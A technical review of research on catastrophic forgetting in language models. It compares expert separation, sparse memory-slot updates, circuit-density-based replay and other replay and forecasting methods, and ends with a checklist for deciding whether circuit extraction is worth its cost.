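Each *p* is the share of the expert's old-task tokens that belong to one kind. N is 4 if four kinds have equal shares, and 1.4 if one kind has 85% and the other three have 5% each. Experts with a higher N had a larger rise in loss on the old task.

The researchers then gave each slice of the attention output its own router and its own experts. This reduced the average fall from 11.2 points to 4.5 in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but only from 5.5 to 5.1 in one with 8 billion. The larger model already forgot less, so it had less to gain from finer separation.

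Complete separation can nearly eliminate forgetting. *Dynamic Mixture of Latent Memories for Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a system trained in stages and tested on mathematics, science and code. When all the stages shared a group of experts, the forgetting score reached 30.5 by the third stage. When each stage had its own group, the forgetting score was zero, and the average test score rose from 51.8 to 73.9. Giving each stage only one expert of its own limited forgetting to 1.1, so keeping the stages apart evidently mattered more than having many experts. The design nearly guarantees this result, since later training can't overwrite experts it doesn't use.

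### Choosing which weights to update

Separation doesn't require large blocks such as experts. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, used a model with 1.3 billion parameters in which a memory layer replaced one MLP. The layer has a million slots, each holding a list of trainable numbers, and the model reads a small selection of slots for each token. When it trains on a new fact, the method updates only the slots that the fact uses much more than ordinary text does. It ranks them with TF-IDF, a formula from document search:

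- score of slot *i* = (reads of slot *i* / reads of all slots) × log((B + 1) / (bᵢ + 1))

The reads are from the current batch of training text. B is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, here 1,000, and bᵢ is how many of those batches use slot *i*.

Suppose a batch about velks makes 10,000 reads. One slot gets 40 of them but is also read in 900 of the ordinary batches, so with natural logarithms it scores 0.004 × 0.105 = 0.0004. Another gets 10 reads but is read in only one ordinary batch, so it scores 0.001 × 6.2 = 0.006. The method would update the second slot first, because changing it is less likely to damage other knowledge.

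The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, updating 500 slots at each step, and tested it on a separate set of general-knowledge questions. They compared the method with training all the weights of an ordinary model and with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

| What training changes | Fall in score on the separate questions |
|---|---|
| All weights | 89% |
| Added weights (LoRA) | 71% |
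| 500 selected memory slots | 11% |

The model with selected slots learned the new facts at least as well as the others. The three methods used different optimisers, but the advantage remained when they all used the same one.

The most informative comparison is within the memory model, where updating every slot that a batch reads still caused serious forgetting. Choosing slots by how often the batch used them, without considering ordinary text, led to about as much learning as the TF-IDF ranking but more forgetting. The gap widened when the method updated only 50 slots.

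Sparse updates thus protect old knowledge best when they avoid the parts of the model that other knowledge depends on. This suggests that keeping pieces of knowledge separate helps protect them, but it doesn't show whether the slots for one fact form clusters.

*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to already trained models and also finds that they learn quickly and forget little. A different way of ranking memory slots improved retention mainly when the new material gave a weak training signal, so the best choice of slots depends on the task.

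### What separation costs

Separating knowledge also prevents one piece from helping another. Korte and colleagues' divided network showed consistently low transfer from the first set of plants to the second, even when both followed the same rule. *CP-MoE* (Liu, 2026) describes the same problem in language models, where isolating experts too strictly limits transfer between tasks, but sharing them too freely overwrites old knowledge. Liu's method first trains a temporary expert on the new task, then uses it to find compatible permanent experts and to protect their important weights during merging.

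Separation also uses up capacity. GPT-2 Large has 756 components, counting attention heads and MLPs. If each concept needed 20 of its own, the model would have room for only 37 of the 1,000 concepts in FICO. Concepts must therefore share components, and any separation between them has to happen at a finer level, such as neurons or memory slots.

Gallen, Baniqued and colleagues (2016), in *Modular Brain Network Organization Predicts Response to Cognitive Training in Older Adults*, found that older adults with more modular brain networks improved more at synthesising complex information. *Brain Network Modularity Predicts Exercise-Related Executive Function Gains in Older Adults* reports a similar relationship for exercise, in two of the three groups that improved. These results are the opposite of what we would expect if modularity simply protected memory but slowed learning. However, both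 studies measured the modularity of the whole brain, not of the circuit for one concept.

### Varying modularity at a fixed density

A first check needs no new training. Researchers could calculate *Q* for the 500 concept circuits that Yao and colleagues extracted, and test whether it correlates with forgetting among concepts with similar density and similar scores after stage 1. They could then test whether each circuit's overlap with the biographies' circuits has a stronger effect than *Q*, to learn which kind of modularity matters more.

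A causal test has to set the structure directly. A small layered network is more suitable than a transformer, because each of its connections has its own weight. The network would learn one set of invented facts and then a second set that doesn't contradict it. For each set, a mask would determine which connections the network can use and train:

1. Draw a random mask for the old facts. Repeatedly pick two connections and exchange their endpoints, keeping the changes that raise *Q*. Make a second mask from the same starting point by keeping the changes that lower it. Both masks have the same density, and every unit keeps its number of connections. Discard pairs that differ clearly in hub concentration or in the number of separate routes from input to output.
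2. For each mask, draw two masks of equal size and similar modularity for the new facts. One shares 10% of its connections with the old mask and the other shares 50%.
3. Train on the old facts until the right answers lead the wrong ones by a set margin, and record how many steps this takes.
4. Train on the new facts until the loss on them reaches a set level. Then measure how many old answers the network has lost.
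5. Repeat this with 30 networks for each of the four combinations of high or low modularity and high or low sharing.

Stopping training at a set level of performance avoids the problem with the resistor networks, where some layouts forgot less because they had learned less. Comparing the 60 modular networks with the other 60 would usually detect a difference in forgetting of half a standard deviation.

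If the modular networks lost fewer old answers at the same level of sharing, that would support the January claim. If they also took more steps to learn the old facts, the trade-off would be real too. If only the amount of sharing mattered, a trainer should measure a circuit's overlap with the later material and ignore its internal modularity. Repeating the test with new facts that follow the same rules as the old ones would show how much the separation reduces transfer.

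## Using circuit structure to decide what to train on

A trainer can't easily rearrange the circuits in a language model, but can choose which old examples to include in new training. In the revised version of their paper, Yao and colleagues used circuit density to make this choice. They call the method circuit-aware experience replay:

1. Train the model on the old facts.
2. At the end of this training, extract a circuit for every concept.
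3. Rank the concepts by the density of their circuits, which correlated with forgetting in the main experiment.
4. Take the top *p*% of concepts and mix their training sentences into the new training text.

The researchers tested the method by training GPT-2 Large on facts from AntiLeakBench and then on the biographies. They compared it with random replay and with gradient replay, which selects the concepts whose examples would currently change the model's weights most. The table gives the percentage of old facts for which the model still ranked the right answer first, which was 1.93% without replay.

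| Replay ratio | Random | Gradient | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.76% | 15.17% | 22.49% |
| 5% | 40.39% | 41.96% | 51.58% |
| 10% | 60.94% | 59.57% | 69.15% |
| 50% | 82.48% | 81.90% | 86.48% |

Circuit replay also gave the highest average logit for the right answer at every ratio, and most often kept the right answer among the top five. Its lead over random replay was about 11 points at the two lowest ratios and 4 points at the highest. Interpolating between the random results suggests that choosing concepts by density does as well as up to about twice as much random replay. By this estimate, circuit replay at 1% matches random replay at about 2%, and circuit replay at 10% matches random replay at roughly 20%.

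The paper reports one number for each condition. At a ratio of 1%, the result of random replay could depend heavily on which few concepts are chosen, so the comparison needs several random draws. All three measures cover only the old facts, so a replay set could score well on them while slowing the model's learning of the biographies.

### What the replay ratio counts

The method is meant to work by protecting the concepts most at risk. If the ratio is a share of concepts, as the description of the method implies, this can explain only a small part of the gain at low ratios. At a ratio of 1 per cent, the model replays about 71 of the 7,140 concepts. If all concepts have the same number of test facts, remembering those 71 perfectly would add at most 1 point to accuracy. Accuracy was 20.6 points higher than without replay, so at least 19.6 points came from facts the model didn't practise. Likewise,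 at least 9.7 of the 10.7 points by which circuit replay beat random replay came from such facts.

The next table shows the same calculation for every ratio. The calculation assumes that the model got every replayed fact right, which gives the lowest possible accuracy on the other facts.

| Replay ratio | Random | Gradient | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.9% | 14.3% | 21.7% |
| 5% | 37.3% | 38.9% | 49.0% |
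| 10% | 56.6% | 55.1% | 65.7% |
| 50% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 73.0% |

Even random replay of 1% helped the other facts considerably. Training on the biographies probably lowers the scores of many old answers together, and replaying a few old facts counteracts this. Some knowledge may also survive when the model no longer ranks the right answer first, as it did in O'Neill and colleagues' experiment.

There are several possible reasons why practising concepts with dense circuits helps the other concepts more than practising random ones. The dense-circuit concepts may have more training sentences, so that 71 of them provide more practice. Their relations and answer words may be more typical of the whole dataset. Or their circuits may share components with many others, so that practising them maintains parts that the other concepts need. In that last case, circuit structure would be useful for almost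 the opposite of the intended reason, because the sharing that supposedly makes dense circuits fragile would also make practising them protect other knowledge.

Researchers could distinguish these explanations by using replay sets with equal numbers of tokens and the same mix of relations, and reporting accuracy separately for replayed and unreplayed facts. If circuit replay still gave higher accuracy, they could check whether the unreplayed facts the model retained were those whose circuits overlapped most with the circuits of replayed facts.

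This argument depends on what the 1% ratio measures. If it is instead a share of the training text, the replay set could cover far more than 71 concepts, and direct protection could explain more of the gain. Counting the concepts, sentences and tokens in each replay set would show what the ratio measures.

### The missing comparison

Yao and colleagues suggest that gradient replay did worse because a large gradient indicates a difficult fact, so the method replays weakly learned facts, where there is little to forget. If so, a trainer should prefer to replay strongly learned facts, and the simplest way to find them is to rank concepts by ℓ₁, the logit of the right answer at the end of learning. The study didn't include this baseline, which is needed because density may predict forgetting only because it correlates with ℓ₁.

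Ranking by ℓ₁ requires running the model once on each prompt, with no corrupted prompts or gradients. Another control would reverse the gradient ranking and replay the facts with the smallest gradients, using scores that already exist. If either method matched circuit replay, there would be no reason to extract circuits.

A third option is to rank concepts by the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer and replay those with the smallest leads. The model is most likely to start getting these concepts wrong, even if it loses more points on others. They are probably quite different from the concepts with the highest ℓ₁, so comparing the two rankings would help show whether replay works by protecting facts the model is at risk of forgetting or by using well-learned facts to support the rest.

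### What extraction costs

Scoring all 7,140 concepts on one GPU took 83.4 minutes with EAP-IG and 11.1 minutes with gradients. Circuit extraction is easy to divide among GPUs, and using ten reduced the time to about 8 minutes. The researchers extracted the circuits once, but someone who updates a model repeatedly would probably have to extract them again before each update, because training changes the circuits.

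The alternative is to use the same computing power for more random replay. With the usual settings, EAP-IG runs the model twice without gradients and five times with them on each prompt. Calculating gradients takes about twice as long as running the model, so scoring a prompt takes as much computing power as training on nearly six sentences of similar length. Finding the 70% threshold takes more. With one prompt per concept, scoring 7,140 concepts takes at least as much computing power as training on 40,000 sentences.

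Suppose each concept has 30 training sentences and the model sees each of them ten times during new training. Raising random replay from 1% to 2% of concepts then adds about 21,000 sentences, counting repeats, which takes less computing power than extracting the circuits. Raising it from 10% to 20% adds about 214,000, which takes roughly five times as much as extraction. On these assumptions, extraction saves computing power only when the replay set is fairly large, although the lead in accuracy is greatest when the set is small. Extraction and replay both take more computation in larger models, so the comparison should be similar for them.

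A good ranking is more useful when computing power isn't the only constraint. A trainer with a fixed budget has to leave out some new text for every old sentence replayed, and one who may store only a few old examples can't increase random replay at all.

### Other uses of circuits in training

Yao and colleagues also propose putting concepts with overlapping circuits in different batches, the groups of examples the model processes before each update. They haven't tested this. Their evidence comes from the co-training experiment, which changed what the model learned as well as the order. Rearranging the batches leaves the related concepts in the training set, so they would still compete, only in different steps. Separating them could even make things worse, because each update can undo part of the previous one, while an update from a shared batch has to suit both concepts.

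The schedule also requires knowing each new concept's circuit in advance, but the circuit forms during training, so the trainer would have to train the model once to plan the schedule. The similarity scores that Yao and colleagues used to choose related concepts are available before training, so a circuit-based schedule would have to beat one based on those scores.

They also propose teaching kinds of facts in an order that helps later learning, for example properties and uses before categories. They measured transfer between pairs of kinds but didn't test a complete order against ordinary shuffled training. Teaching one kind at a time could cause the model to forget the earlier ones. Circuits also aren't much help in choosing the order. Circuit convergence had a strong negative correlation with transfer, but it measures the overlap between the circuit that forms after a related first stage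 and the one that forms after the biographies. A trainer can calculate it only after training the model both ways, when the amount of transfer is already known.

*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces CircuitLoRA, a version of LoRA that uses circuits to decide how many trainable weights to add to each layer. Ordinary LoRA adds similar numbers throughout the model. CircuitLoRA compares a task's circuits before and after fine-tuning, finds the five layers whose edges changed most, and adds more weights to those layers.

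The table shows accuracy on five mathematical tasks, averaged over five training runs. CircuitLoRA and a control that chose its five layers at random each added weights equal to 0.72% of the model's size. Ordinary LoRA added 0.88%.

| Task | Ordinary LoRA | Random layers | CircuitLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 78.4% | 77.5% | 82.7% |
| Multiplication and division | 95.5% | 95.5% | 96.0% |
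| Number sequences | 83.4% | 81.7% | 92.2% |
| Least common multiple | 91.2% | 90.4% | 92.6% |
| Linear functions | 97.3% | 97.7% | 99.4% |

The paper reports an average improvement of 2.46% over standard LoRA. The comparison with random layers is good evidence that the choice of layers matters. But the method needs the circuit from after fine-tuning, so the trainer must fine-tune the model once to find the layers and then again to use them. After the first run, the trainer could instead choose the layers whose weights changed most, without extracting circuits, but the researchers didn't test this.

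They found a partial way to avoid the extra run. For problems with two operations, such as (61 − 45) × 45, they chose layers by combining the circuits for the separate operations. Accuracy was 65.5%, compared with 67.2% with the circuit for the whole task and 62.3% with random layers. A trainer who already had circuits for simple tasks could therefore reuse them for a more complex one.

*Constructive Circuit Amplification* (2025) goes further and updates only the sparse part of a model that circuit analysis identifies, using examples of the model's reasoning. It reports that these updates improve mathematical reasoning. Neither this method nor CircuitLoRA uses density or hub concentration, so their success doesn't show that a circuit's shape predicts learning or forgetting.

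| Use of circuits | What the trainer needs | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying concepts with dense circuits | One circuit per concept after learning | Yes, with one model and one set of facts |
| Separating concepts with overlapping circuits | Circuits for concepts the model hasn't learned yet | No |
| Ordering kinds of facts | Measurements of transfer between kinds | Only in pairs |
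| CircuitLoRA | Circuits from before and after fine-tuning | Yes, on mathematical tasks |
| Updating only a circuit | A circuit from examples of reasoning | Yes, on mathematical reasoning |

### Forecasting forgetting from pairs of examples

Ranking old concepts by density gives the same order whatever the model learns next, but which old facts it forgets may depend on the new fact. In *What Will My Model Forget?*, Jin and Ren (2024) predicted forgetting separately for each pair of old and new examples. They corrected a language model's mistakes one at a time and recorded which old examples it then got wrong, usually 1–10% of the examples it had previously answered correctly.

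They used these records to train a second model to forecast the forgetting. It represents each example as a list of numbers, *h*, and calculates:

- chance that learning example *i* causes the model to forget example *j* = σ(hᵢ · hⱼ + bⱼ)

The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The term bⱼ reflects how often the model forgot example *j* after earlier corrections, so it measures the example's general tendency to be forgotten, much as density is supposed to. The dot product adds the effect of the particular new example.

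Jin and Ren compared this with a baseline that used only the frequency of past forgetting. They measured the forecasts with F1, a score out of 100 that is high when a method identifies most of the forgotten examples and wrongly flags few others. They also replayed the examples that each method predicted the model would forget. The last three columns show how much accuracy on old examples fell after a series of corrections.

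| Model and what the correction trained | F1, frequency | F1, pairs | Fall, random replay | Fall, frequency | Fall, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART0, all weights | 55.8 | 67.2 | 5.8% | 4.6% | 1.6% |
| FLAN-T5 Large, all weights | 48.4 | 51.5 | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| FLAN-T5 Large, LoRA | 43.9 | 48.7 | 3.3% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| FLAN-T5 3B, LoRA | 41.4 | 43.0 | 1.9% | 1.2% | 0.1% |

Replay based on frequency beat random replay in all four cases, which supports the idea that some examples are generally more fragile than others. Forecasts for pairs improved results further in three of the four. A method that ranks each concept once, as density does, can't provide this further improvement.

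The general tendency to be forgotten, bⱼ, was more useful when the new material came from unfamiliar tasks. For BART0, the F1 of the pair forecasts dropped from 75 on familiar tasks to 50 on unfamiliar ones, slightly above the 46 for frequency alone. Without bⱼ, the F1 on unfamiliar tasks was 35. Density might also be useful when the new material is unfamiliar, especially for facts with no history of forgetting. But these experiments corrected individual errors in a few dozen training steps, so the forecasts may not work as well over a long run of continual pre-training.

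*Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (2024) forecasts forgetting from a table of how past tasks affected each old example. It treats the effects of a new task as missing entries and fills them in from the pattern of the other entries, without analysing the examples themselves. Both approaches need records of earlier updates, whereas a trainer can measure density before any update.

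### Forecasting how much a model forgets overall

Other research predicts the total amount of forgetting instead of which facts a model forgets. *RL's Razor* (2025) compares reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own outputs according to how well they score, with supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to reproduce given answers. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting at the same performance on the new task. The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's outputs on the new task had moved from those of the original model. The measure is called KL divergence:

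- KL divergence = sum over possible outputs of p₀ × log(p₀ / p₁)

Here p₀ is the original model's probability for an output, and p₁ is the new model's. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that KL divergence explained 96% of the variance in forgetting. This is surprising because measuring the divergence involves no old examples.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 (27% of the variance) across several models, methods and datasets. A larger divergence didn't always go with more forgetting. The two results may differ because of the tasks, since the stronger one came mostly from synthetic tasks.

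Neither figure is comparable with the correlation of about 0.46 between density and forgetting, because KL divergence is used to compare whole training runs, while density is used to compare concepts within one run. A trainer could use KL divergence as a warning that a run needs more replay, but not to choose which facts to replay.

### Why replay works better than protecting weights

If density did identify fragile concepts, a trainer might want to protect the weights in their circuits instead of replaying their facts. The usual way is regularisation, which penalises changes to important weights. If θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* its value before the new training and ωᵢ its importance, training minimises:

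- loss on the new text + (k/2) × sum of ωᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Wang, Shang and colleagues analysed this mathematically in a simplified one-layer transformer. They conclude that regularisation slows the forgetting of facts but doesn't change the end result of training, because only some of the weights that store a fact count as important. Replay does change the end result. If a share α of the training text is new, the model's predictions settle on a mixture that gives the new answers weight α and the old ones 1 − α. Experiments with small multi-layer models agreed with this.

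The theory implies that without replay, the model eventually forgets all the old facts, whatever their circuits look like. A measure of fragility such as density could then predict only which facts the model forgets first. That is still useful for a short update but much less so for a long one.

Another of their results suggests spreading replay widely. They replayed either one biography for every person or two biographies for half the people. The number of replayed tokens was about the same, but the model forgot noticeably less when everyone was included. In Yao and colleagues' comparison, circuit replay beat random replay, but both concentrated on a few concepts. Replaying one sentence from each of many concepts might outperform both.

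The researchers also tested a method for trainers who no longer have the old text. They prompted the original model with snippets of the new text and used its continuations as replay. Trained on equal amounts of new text and replay, Pythia-160M got the first token of the answer right for 55.9% of old facts when the snippets were those that received the most attention, and for 19.0% when they were random. The method is meant to practise old knowledge that overlaps with the new text, so this is more evidence that a good replay set depends on what the model is about to learn.

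How a trainer uses the replayed examples also affects forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* compared training the model to predict the next word in old text with training it to match the original model's probabilities. Matching the probabilities caused slightly less forgetting, so any comparison of replay sets should use the same loss for all of them.

### Measuring forgetting during training

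A trainer may not need a forecast at all. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, choose replay examples by measuring what the model has already started to forget. At each step, they take a pool of old and new passages twice as large as the batch, score each passage, and train on the half with the highest scores:

- score of an old passage = current loss − loss of the original model
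- score of a new passage = current loss − loss of a model already trained on the new material

Suppose the loss on an old passage has risen from 2.0 to 2.3, giving it a score of 0.3. A new passage with a loss of 2.8, on which the specialised model reaches 2.6, scores only 0.2, so the old passage has priority. At the beginning, every old passage scores zero and the model trains almost entirely on new text, but replay increases as the model forgets.

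The researchers adapted a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model to legal text. With their method, loss on general text rose by 0.071, 43% less than the 0.125 rise with a fixed 10% of replay, and the model learned the legal text equally well. Accuracy on tests of general abilities fell by 4.9 points instead of 6.7.

When they adapted the same model to German, the method gave the most replay to the kinds of text that the model forgot most without replay (a correlation of 0.88), which fixed replay doesn't do. If the model forgot one kind of text by one unit more than another without replay, 0.78 units of that difference remained when replay was a fixed 32% of the training text. With the new method, 0.39 units remained, although replay made up only 24% of the text.

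This is stronger evidence for targeted replay than the AntiLeakBench results, because it covers larger models and measures both old and new knowledge. However, the trainer must first train the specialised model and then score twice as many passages as the main model trains on. The advantage on ability tests was smaller for Qwen models. Their original training data isn't public, so the researchers used Nemotron's data instead.

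*When to Review* (2026) applies a similar idea to individual examples, borrowing spaced repetition from human study. Each time an old example comes up for review, the method measures how well the model predicts it and schedules the next review sooner if the prediction is poor. *MSSR* (2026) notes that adjusting replay based on accuracy or loss generally improves retention, but that frequent evaluation takes a lot of compute.

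Density has one advantage over these methods, which is that a trainer knows it before any forgetting happens, so it could help someone who has to choose a small replay set in advance and delete the other old examples. If the old examples remain available throughout training, measuring the loss on them is more direct and works for any text, whereas circuit extraction works only for facts with a clear right answer and a suitable wrong one.

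### Deciding whether to extract circuits

1. **Try random replay first.** *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) found that models with 50% replay matched or beat models trained on all the old and new data together, judged by average validation performance. If random replay at an affordable ratio retains enough, stop there.
2. **Check that the method fits.** The old material must be a list of facts with known answers, and the trainer must still have sentences that state them. For general web text, use a method based on loss.
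3. **Compare the costs.** Estimate how many more randomly chosen sentences would give the same retention as circuit replay. If training on them costs less than scoring every concept, and there is room for them, use more random replay.
4. **Run a small trial.** Take about 1,000 concepts and a short piece of the real new training. Extracting this many circuits from GPT-2 Large takes about 12 minutes. Compare circuit replay with the baselines below, using the same number of replayed tokens and the same loss for each.
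5. **Measure three results separately:** accuracy on the replayed facts, accuracy on the other old facts, and learning of the new material.

| Baseline | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Random concepts, drawn five times | How much results vary by chance |
| One sentence from each of as many concepts as possible | Whether wide coverage matters more than ranking |
| Highest ℓ₁ | Whether density only reflects strong learning |
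| Smallest lead over the best wrong answer | Whether rescuing endangered facts works better |
| Smallest gradients | Whether a cheap measure of strong learning is enough |
| Largest rise in loss early in the new training | Whether observing forgetting is better than forecasting it |

Circuit replay is worth continuing only if the model retains more old answers than it does with the best baseline, without learning the new material less well. The improvement in retention should also be larger than the variation between repeated runs. With 2,000 test facts, sampling error alone can produce a gap of about 3 percentage points between two methods.

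If ranking by ℓ₁ does as well as circuit replay, there is no need to extract circuits, even if circuit replay clearly beats random selection. If circuit replay does better, it is worth repeating the trial with a different set of facts and different new material before using circuit replay on a full training run, because a ranking that works for one update may not work for the next.
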